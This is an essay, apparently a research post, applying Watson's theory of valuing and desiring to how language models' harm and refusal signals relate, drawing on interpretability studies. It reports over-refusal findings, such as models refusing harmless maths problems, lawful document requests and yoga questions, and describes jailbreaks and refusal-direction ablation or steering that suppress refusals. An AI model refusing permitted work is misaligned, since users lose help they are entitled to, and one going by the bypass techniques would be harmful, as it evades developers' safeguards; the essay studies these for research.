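Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and leaves 30% of the time. The estimated rate of leaving without refusing is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If the refusal rate falls to 0 and the leaving rate stays the same, the estimate rises to 1 × 0.3 = 30%. The model hasn't replaced refusing with leaving, because it leaves no more often than before. With the third method, the question, two of the three altered versions left less often.

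Ensign and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tended to make leaving itself more common, which this arithmetic can't explain. Role play may partly explain it, since many jailbreaks involve role play and models sometimes leave when a user asks for it even without a jailbreak. Across models, the refusal rate didn't predict the leaving rate. If refusing and leaving both served a single desire not to help, the two rates should tend to rise together.

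Even if leaving did show such a desire, that would count against the third premise. A model that still leaves after the refusal direction is removed must have another source for its tendency to leave. The desire would then be elsewhere in the network, and the refusal direction would be only one way the desire affects what the model writes.

Some evidence supports reading the refusal signal as a decision. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last prompt token group by whether the model goes on to refuse, as one would expect of a decision that later steps carry out. But in Chua and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal signal stayed active under reworded jailbreaks and the model still answered. If the signal was a decision, the model either reversed it or failed to carry it out.

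This reading would also undermine the argument about Watson more than the habit reading does. An agent reaches a decision after considering its motives, so the decision isn't one of them. It might instead express an all-things-considered judgment that the model should refuse, and on Watson's account the evaluational system produces judgments of that kind. The refusal signal would then be closer to an evaluation than the harm signal is.

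On present evidence, the refusal signal looks more like a habit than a desire, at least in models of around 8 billion parameters. But habits can include motives as well as reflexes. Watson describes motives that people acquire by habituation, and these are the closest parallel in his essay to over-refusal.

### Aversions that come from upbringing

Watson describes a person who no longer sees any reason to stay married but still recoils from divorce and calls it wicked. He calls this aversion an acculturated desire. In another of his examples, someone is reluctant to move away from their family, and feels guilty at the thought, because of how they grew up and not because they have weighed their duties and interests. Watson says, in Freud's terms, that people can be as dissociated from the demands of the super-ego, or internalised authority, as from those of the id.

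Refusals tend to sound like the super-ego because they mention ethics and safety. As the divorce example shows, moral language can accompany an aversion that the person's current judgments don't support.

Safety training can produce something similar. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that when developers pair harmful requests with refusals, models also learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests. One training example asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Without the harmful parts, it became a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". A version of Llama 3 8B that seldom refused anything turned down about 4% of these harmless rewrites. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it turned down all of them.

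Even when the training gave most of its weight to ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers, the model refused 71% of the rewrites. It refused 45% of rewordings further from the original requests, such as one about how to obtain documents safely from an office. So the model refused less often as the wording moved away from what it had seen in training.

Like the divorce example, over-refusal is a learned response that goes beyond anything that could justify it. It can also occur when the harm signal marks a request as harmless, which looks like an aversion without a supporting judgment. The resemblance is closest if the harm signal is a judgment, which remains uncertain.

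In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) seem to have found a model refusing against its own better judgment. They inserted an unrelated alarming word into harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B sometimes answered. In a separate chat, they asked the same model which word didn't belong. Even where the model picked out the inserted word with over 90% probability, the word raised the refusal rate by between 19 and 33 percentage points, depending on its position.

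A person who said "that word is irrelevant" and recoiled anyway would closely resemble Watson's examples. But the model identified the word in one conversation and refused in another. In a related test, researchers added strongly "feared" words to harmless prompts, and in nearly 99% of the refusals the model treated the word as part of the request. The model may have misunderstood what the user wanted, which would be a mistaken belief about the request rather than an aversion that persists despite a judgment.

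Refusal also differs from an aversion because it depends more on wording and style. Someone with an aversion to divorce will be just as uneasy if a lawyer calls it the dissolution of a marriage. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in harmless prompts that models had refused, refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Adding a word such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to a harmful request also made Qwen3.5-4B refuse less, and the model then answered in that style. An aversion to helping with harm shouldn't depend much on the style of the answer.

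Sometimes over-refusal has no recognisable object. In one of Xue and colleagues' experiments, safety training left the Llama model refusing 96% of a set of school maths problems, even though the training included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. Replacing those with 248 harmless examples that resembled the harmful requests reduced the rate to 1%. The model seems to have learned to refuse by default, and the better-chosen examples taught it when not to. It hadn't acquired an aversion to arithmetic in the way that Watson's person acquired one to divorce.

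The two cases also have different histories. Watson's person once held the belief that the aversion still reflects, but nothing suggests that a model first judged filing cabinets dangerous and later changed its mind. Over-refusal is more like the behavior of a child who was warned about strangers and learned to run from all of them without forming any view about them.

### Why a steered model calls yoga dangerous

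A refusal can include what sounds like an evaluation. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. Without intervention, the model listed benefits such as flexibility and less back pain. When they added the refusal direction, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that poses can strain the body.

Watson describes something like this in people. He says a desire may temporarily "color" what appear to be a person's evaluations, so that they are inclined to think or say its object is good only while they have the desire. Someone who badly wants to skip a party may become convinced, for that evening, that parties are a waste of time. When they are calm again, they are likely to regret having been influenced. If the refusal signal is an aversion, perhaps adding it coloured the model's evaluation of yoga.

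The reply also has a simpler explanation. Once it has declined to discuss yoga, a reason is likely to follow, and the reasons in refusals are usually about danger. Strain on the body is one of the few dangers that fit yoga. On this account, the model wrote that yoga was harmful because it was already writing a refusal, and no judgment of harm caused the refusal.

A third possibility is that the direction carried information about harm. Khindkar and Povarova found that a similar direction made a model talk about harm even in refusals that had nothing to do with danger. In that case, the intervention may have in effect given the model the information that yoga was harmful, without any desire influencing its judgment.

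Zhao and colleagues' bomb example counts somewhat against the first explanation. If steering towards refusal made everything look more harmful, a steered model should be even more likely to agree that making a bomb could cause harm, but it answered "No". The second explanation covers both replies, because the direction would bring out whichever words of refusal suit the context. Those words are "No" when the question allows only "Certainly" or "No", and an apology followed by a warning when the question is an open one about yoga. But the push towards "No" could also have hidden a moderate rise in the harm signal, and the two experiments used different models and different refusal directions.

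An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving Gemma the opening words of the yoga refusal without adding the direction. If the model went on to call yoga dangerous, the opening would be enough to explain the warning. If it went back to listing benefits, the direction must have done more than produce the opening. The experimenter could then measure the harm signal while the steered model was still processing the question, to see whether yoga registered as harmful.

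Until someone does this, the yoga reply is poor evidence that refusal works like one of Watson's colouring desires. His phrase "think or say" covers two things that usually go together in people, but a steered model's replies show only what it says.

### What moves a model to answer a harmful request?

In Watson's cases of conflict, some motive leads the person to act against their own judgment, as the kleptomaniac's desire to steal does. When a model answers a request that it registers as harmful, the refusal signal can't be that motive, because it pushes the model toward refusing. A weak refusal signal doesn't explain the answer either, because a lack of resistance to doing something isn't a motive to do it.

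The obvious candidate for a motive is a trained tendency to comply. Developers train chat models to do what users ask, and this training covers far more situations than refusal training does. It also gives models a flexibility that refusal seems to lack. A model can comply by writing a proof, translating a letter or picking an option from a list, and it usually still complies when the format changes. By Stalnaker's standard, complying looks more like pursuing an end than refusing does. But "it wants to do what the user asks" fits almost any successful output, so this description may explain little beyond the fact that the training worked.

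In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) give some evidence that compliance is more than a lack of refusal. They found a direction for a compliant persona by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to be compliant and when it was instructed to be the opposite. If compliance were just the absence of refusal, this direction should be opposite to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity near −1. The similarity was about −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the compliant direction still cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2%.

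More than half of Llama's replies were then incoherent, so much of what replaced refusal wasn't compliance. Zhong and Li's most striking control is also less informative than it looks. Removing the persona direction restored almost all refusals, but they removed it at the layer where they had just added it, which mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it slightly later is a better test, and in Llama that restored most refusals. The results show that a compliant persona can suppress refusal, but not that this is what happens when a model answers a harmful request without steering.

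The multiple-choice experiment is closer to an ordinary case because only the prompt suppressed refusal. Attention heads are separate units within an attention layer. Disabling ten of the heads that contributed most to producing an answer letter in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of a typical refusal opening from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers did neither. The effect is small, but it suggests that producing an answer and refusing compete inside the model.

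If compliance is the opposing motive, answering a harmful request may be more like weakness of will than compulsion. Gorman, in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, argues that a compulsive person acts on a desire only to get rid of it, while a weak-willed person would, on reflection, give some weight to acting on it for another reason. Gorman's example of weakness is Sam, who judges that she should study for an exam but goes to a party she really wants to attend. A chat model might well give weight to being helpful, if it gives weight to anything. Sam would then be a better comparison than a kleptomaniac.

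The opposing motive also changes the role of the refusal signal. Assume for the moment that the harm signal is a judgment:

| Case | Judgment | What prevails | Role of the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request answered | Helping would be harmful | The tendency to comply | Supports the judgment, but too weakly |
| Harmless request refused | Helping would be harmless | The refusal signal | Opposes the judgment |

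Only the second case fits the pairing of the harmfulness judgment with valuing and the refusal signal with desiring. In the first, the refusal signal matches the harmfulness judgment. Watson holds that to value something is partly to want it, so a refusal signal that arises because a request is harmful could be the motivational part of the model's valuing. The conflicting desire would then be the tendency to comply.

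For Watson, a want's source determines whether it is a value or a mere desire. A refusal signal triggered by a harm judgment and one triggered by an alarming word could therefore differ in the way that matters to him, even if they point in exactly the same direction. Models also refuse requests they can't carry out, which adds a source unrelated to harm. Under the third premise, the refusal signal is one kind of thing, but steering can't establish that, because adding the direction by hand bypasses whatever would normally have produced it.

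## Does separating the two signals show two systems?

If the harm signal is an evaluation and the refusal signal is a motive, then according to the fourth premise, their separability is enough to give the model an evaluational system and a motivational system. Neuropsychologists have debated a similar inference for decades, that two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind if brain damage can destroy one and spare the other.

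### What a dissociation shows

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, describes a classic case in which a patient known as HM had surgery that removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards.

Losing one ability while keeping another is a single dissociation. HM's dissociation fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. On that theory, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more, and his surgery might have removed only the extra part.

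The same theory implied that nobody with a damaged short-term memory could form long-term memories normally. When Elizabeth Warrington told her fellow neuropsychologist Tim Shallice about a patient, KF, who seemed to do so, he said it was theoretically impossible. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he did as well as anyone on a test of learning paired items. HM and KF form a double dissociation, because each had lost the ability that the other had kept. KF's case shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

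The evidence on harm and refusal consists mostly of cases like HM's. Retrained models stop refusing but still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This would also happen if refusal depended on the harm signal plus something else. A case like KF's would be a model that had lost its harm signal but still refused the right requests. Over-refusal isn't such a case, because a model that refuses a request it registers as harmless still has its harm signal. The closest case is Qwen 2.5 14B, which still refused most harmful requests after Orgad and colleagues removed its detection weights. But the removal may only have stopped it from answering "yes", without removing its harm signal.

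A single dissociation can still rule out some theories. The psychologist Nick Chater points to patients who can read real words but not made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading. Similarly, the retrained models count against the theory that a single signal both registers harm and produces refusal.

### How one system can produce a double dissociation

Finding the missing half would not show that there are two systems, because damage to one system can look like damage to two. Suppose one system performs two tasks, and performance on task 1 survives moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

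| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, moderate damage | 95% | 60% |
| B, severe damage | 5% | 20% |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse, although B just has more of the same damage. Shallice's solution was to require that A do better than B on task 1 and that B do better than A on task 2. These two patients fail that test because A does better than B on both tasks.

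Even a pattern that passes Shallice's test may not come from separate systems. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites two patients who show the same contrast. One could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

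Yet the network had no separate part for either kind of word. It had learned 40 words, and the concrete ones had more features of meaning, so the network relied more on "clean-up" units, which refined the meaning, to read them. For the abstract words, it relied more on the direct connections from the letters. Damaging the connections to the clean-up units caused more errors on concrete words, and damaging the connections from the letters caused more errors on abstract words.

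Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module", since the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He also warns that very small networks can produce double dissociations by accident, because losing a single unit may change the output drastically. But his point about terminology doesn't support the fourth premise, because two parts of a network can contribute by different amounts to different tasks without being anything like reason and appetite.

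McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced opposite deficits in a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. The undamaged network got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones. When they hid the regular ending 60% of the time, to simulate hearing loss, it learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones. An observer who saw only these scores might have inferred separate systems for regular and irregular verbs.

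Davies accepts that such examples are possible but still treats double dissociations as evidence. He thinks neuropsychologists argue as other scientists do, by asking which theory best explains the data, so a double dissociation can support the existence of separate components without proving it.

To combine the cases of HM and KF, neuropsychologists have to assume that the two men's minds had the same structure before their injuries. Researchers who compare copies of one language model don't need this assumption, because the copies are identical until someone alters them. The assumption fails between model families, however. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, OLMo's moral judgment hardly changed but Llama's got worse.

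Neuropsychologists also assume that damage removes components without adding new ones. Ablation roughly fits this assumption, but steering doesn't, because it adds a signal that the model didn't produce. A refusal caused by steering shows that the added direction can make the model refuse, but something else may cause its normal refusals.

### A thermostat with a broken relay

A thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15 degrees. Its sensor registers the cold, but the relay that should switch on the heating is broken, so the room stays cold. In another thermostat, the sensor is broken and the relay has jammed shut, so the heating stays on. Registering cold and heating the room can therefore each happen without the other, even in a device that doesn't value warmth.

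A model that answers a request despite a high harm reading could be like the thermostat with the broken relay. The comparison helps engineers work out what to repair, and it doesn't require the model to value anything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts written in code, points out that refusal rates alone can't show whether a model's harm representation has degraded or whether later steps have stopped using it. A degraded representation calls for more or better safety data, while a failure to use it calls for a repair to the later steps. The training method of Chua and colleagues is meant to make the second kind of repair by strengthening the link between harm and refusal.

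The thermostat example shows that separability doesn't help to establish the second and third premises, because cutting the wire that leads from a sensor doesn't turn the sensor into an evaluation. It isn't a counterexample to the fourth premise, which applies only to agents that already have an evaluation and a motive.

### Two sources of motivation

The fourth premise fails for another reason. Imagine a mortal being that, like Watson's God, is motivated only by its judgment of what is good. Whenever it judges that it should do something, the judgment produces an urge to do it. A drug that blocked the urge would leave the judgment intact, so this being's evaluation and motive are separable. But it doesn't have the split that interests Watson, because all its motivation comes from its judgment.

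Watson's distinction is between independent sources of motivation, not between knowing something and acting on it. He quotes Plato, who describes two guiding principles within each person, an innate desire for pleasure and an acquired judgment about what is best, and says that "now one gains the mastery, now the other". If a model's refusal signal merely passed on its harm signal, removing the refusal signal would, like giving the drug, stop the model from acting on its judgment without revealing a second source of motivation.

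Whether a motive is independent in this sense depends on what sustains it now, not where it came from. Watson notes that people can cultivate an appetite because they value it, but that the resulting desire can persist even if their values change. Likewise, a refusal signal could have developed during training because of the harm signal and later become independent of it.

To fit Watson's theory, the harm signal must influence what the model does, but it can't always determine it. If it never inclined the model to do anything, that would count against its being a value, by the test Watson used in *Free Agency*. If it always prevailed, there would be no conflict to observe. A simple rule illustrates the possibilities. Let h be the harm reading, w the weight it carries and c the strength of the push to comply, and suppose the model declines when

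w × h > c

A model with w = 0 never declines a request, however harmful, as long as there is any push to comply. With w = 1 and no push to comply, it always declines a request with h = 4. If the push to comply (c) varies, the same model declines that request when c = 2 and answers it when c = 6. Only in this last case can the harm signal outweigh a rival at some times and be outweighed at others.

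There is evidence of partial influence. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of harm in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They found a harm direction for each category by comparing closely matched requests, such as plans for growing cannabis and for growing tomatoes in a hidden indoor operation. They then removed from each direction the part it shared with harm in general.

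They added what was left to harmless requests and measured how much more often the model labeled a request as potentially harmful and how often it refused. In Qwen, the direction for hate, harassment and violence increased judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points and produced refusals 1.0% of the time, compared with 5.1 points and 7.1% for the direction for illegal activity. So a large change in a model's stated judgments of harm may have little effect on its refusals.

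Across the 11 categories, however, directions that had more effect on judgments of harm also tended to cause more refusals. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. The contrast between Qwen's two directions is also less certain than it looks, because with about 100 prompts it amounts to roughly seven refusals against one. Park and colleagues steered the template tokens in the refusal test but not in the judgment test, so a direction could have caused refusals through its effect on those tokens.

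Partial influence of the harm signal on refusal still isn't enough to show two systems. A thermostat with a loose relay might switch on the heating on seven cold days out of ten. On the other three, its sensor would have no effect because of a bad contact, not a competing preference for the cold. A defender of the Watsonian reading therefore also has to identify a rival motive, and the best candidate so far is the trained tendency to comply. Unless something like that opposes the harm signal, a model that answers a harmful request may just have a faulty link between judging harm and refusing.

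Weakness of will raises the same issue. According to the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*, Donald Davidson held that a person shows it if they act intentionally while believing that they could do something else and judging that the alternative would be better, all things considered. *The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) applies the idea to language models that "know" the correct answer but fail to act on it, and proposes a benchmark that measures when a model's response contradicts its own earlier commitments. But a mismatch between judgment and behaviour isn't always weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* gives the example of a parent who decides to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes and hits the switch. To call a model weak-willed for answering a request, we would have to know that it judged refusing to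 be better and that it answered intentionally. Weakness of will therefore can't be evidence for the second and third premises, because it presupposes much of what they assert.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

At least four explanations could account for the mismatches between harm readings and refusals:

- **Two Watsonian systems.** The harm signal is a consideration against helping, and it competes with motives that don't depend on it.
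- **A belief and a response policy.** The harm signal is a factual belief, and training has given the model a policy for what to do at each level of harm in each setting.
- **One process with successive stages.** The model estimates harm and then turns the estimate into a refusal.
- **A classifier and a verbal habit.** The model has learned to classify requests by harm. It has also learned to produce words of refusal in response to certain cues, and a high harm reading may be one of them.

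| Explanation | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Watsonian systems | The objection to harm prevails | A rival motive prevails, but the objection may still show, as in a warning | An aversion prevails over the judgment | Judgment and motives agree |
| Belief and policy | Believed harm exceeds the policy's limit | The limit is higher in this setting | The policy also covers other cues | Believed harm is below the limit |
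| Successive stages | A high harm reading leads to refusal | The signal fades or meets a block on the way | The harm reading is wrongly high, or a later stage misfires | A low harm reading leads to an answer |
| Classifier and habit | Familiar cues trigger words of refusal | The wording or format doesn't trigger them | Alarming words trigger them | Nothing triggers them |

Every explanation allows all four combinations, so the existence of mismatched requests doesn't favour Watson's. The explanations differ in their other predictions.

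The successive-stages account fits the order of events in Sarvam-30B, where Kompella and Mahajan found the harm signal in the middle layers and refusal near the end. It also fits Kwon's finding that refusal mainly tracks harm, though it explains less well the over-refusals Kwon saw at low harm readings. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task is also hard to reconcile with the account, because the harm signal changed an answer about harm and so isn't just a step towards refusal.

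That result is easy to explain if the harm signal is a belief, because a belief can inform both an answer about harm and a decision to refuse. A refusal policy can also vary with the setting, which would explain why models with tools refused less even when the harm signal was equally strong. But unless researchers specify the policy in advance, they can fit one to almost any pattern of refusals.

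An experiment by Reblitz-Richardson suggests how narrow the policy might be. For 42 matched pairs of requests, he replaced part of OLMo 3 7B's activation for one request with the corresponding part from the other. He first replaced only a single harm direction, then included more and more of the model's moral content. As he included more, the effect on moral judgment grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what the harm direction had achieved alone.

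OLMo's refusals therefore seem to respond to a narrow harm cue rather than to everything the model represents about right and wrong. An all-things-considered judgment should take more into account, so the result fits a simple policy or a habit better than it fits Watson's evaluational system. The result may not generalise, because in a similar but less thorough test, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals drew on broader moral content. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, refusal responded to harm, but the model's own written reasoning could lead it to refuse or not to refuse. That looks more like weighing considerations, although the text of an argument might also influence a model the way any other prompt does.

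The verbal habit best explains the bomb example from Zhao and colleagues, since a motive to avoid harm shouldn't make a model deny that a bomb could cause harm. The habit also explains why synonyms and multiple-choice formats reduce refusals so easily. It doesn't explain the warnings that Llama 3.1 8B gave when Wu and colleagues raised its harm recognition, because a warning isn't a stock refusal.

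Watson's account would predict behaviour such as a warning, because an objection outweighed by the tendency to comply might still affect how the model complies. A policy of answering doubtful requests with a warning would also produce this behaviour. None of these results favours two Watsonian systems over a belief and a policy. The explanations can also be combined, since a model's policy could use the harm signal to determine when to trigger a habit of refusal.

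### An experiment without refusal

Refusal is a poor test of these explanations because all four link it to harm. A better experiment would remove refusal and test whether the harm signal still affects the model's choices.

Suppose a user asks a model to choose between two plans for clearing a blocked drain. Plan A uses a strong chemical, which is quick but might send fumes into the flat next door. Plan B uses a plunger and takes longer. The user cares only about speed. Both plans count as helping, so the model has no reason to refuse, and the experimenter could also remove the refusal direction to make sure it doesn't. Removing that direction could disturb the harm signal, so the experimenter would have to measure the signal again afterwards.

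The experimenter would then add the harmfulness direction only at the tokens that describe plan A. Adding it throughout the prompt would make both plans register as more harmful and might leave the choice unchanged. Park and colleagues similarly steered only the tokens of a request embedded in a longer question. If the model chose plan A 60% of the time without steering, 57% with a random direction of the same size and 30% with the harmfulness direction, the harmfulness direction would have lowered the rate by 27 points more than the random one.

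Such a shift could still be superficial, because the direction might just make the model less likely to write "plan A". To check, the experimenter could ask which plan is more dangerous. If the shift isn't superficial, the same steering should now make the model more likely to answer "plan A".

The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Effect of raising the harm signal for plan A |
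|---|---|
| Two Watsonian systems | The model avoids plan A or warns about it, but a strong enough rival motive can outweigh this |
| Belief and policy | The model avoids plan A only if its policy covers choices like this one |
| Successive stages | The choice doesn't change, because the signal's route to action runs through refusal |
| Classifier and habit | The choice doesn't change, although the model calls plan A more dangerous when asked |

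The experiment should also include open-ended tasks. The model could write its own plan for clearing the drain, and people who don't know which replies came from steered models could rate how dangerous each plan is. They should count warnings separately from refusals. Park and colleagues counted any reply containing "advise against" as a refusal, so their figures don't separate refusals from replies that help but add a caution.

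An experimenter would test for a rival motive by varying the pressure to comply while keeping the harm signal fixed. The user might mention that plan A would be convenient, or insist on it repeatedly. On Watson's account, getting the model to comply should take more pressure when the harm signal is stronger. The model might also keep warning about the fumes after complying. A loose connection between harm and action would not produce this pattern, because its failures wouldn't depend on how strongly the user pressed for plan A.

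Published experiments cover parts of this design. The reply inversion task and Reblitz-Richardson's removal of refusal from OLMo both measured judgments, not choices between actions. Orgad and colleagues often got incoherent text, not safer replies, from models that could neither refuse nor write harmful content. That result is weak evidence against Watson's account, because the researchers damaged the models' ability to write such content and didn't change the harm signal.

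If the harm signal did shift the model's choices, a defender of the belief-and-policy account could explain the shift as a trained preference for safer plans. That explanation would be reasonable if the shift appeared only in tasks like those used in training. It would be much weaker if the shift appeared in unfamiliar tasks and depended on both the size of the harm and the benefit of accepting it. Such a general policy would rank outcomes by how good or bad they are and favour actions that lead to better ones, which is most of what Watson requires of an evaluational system.
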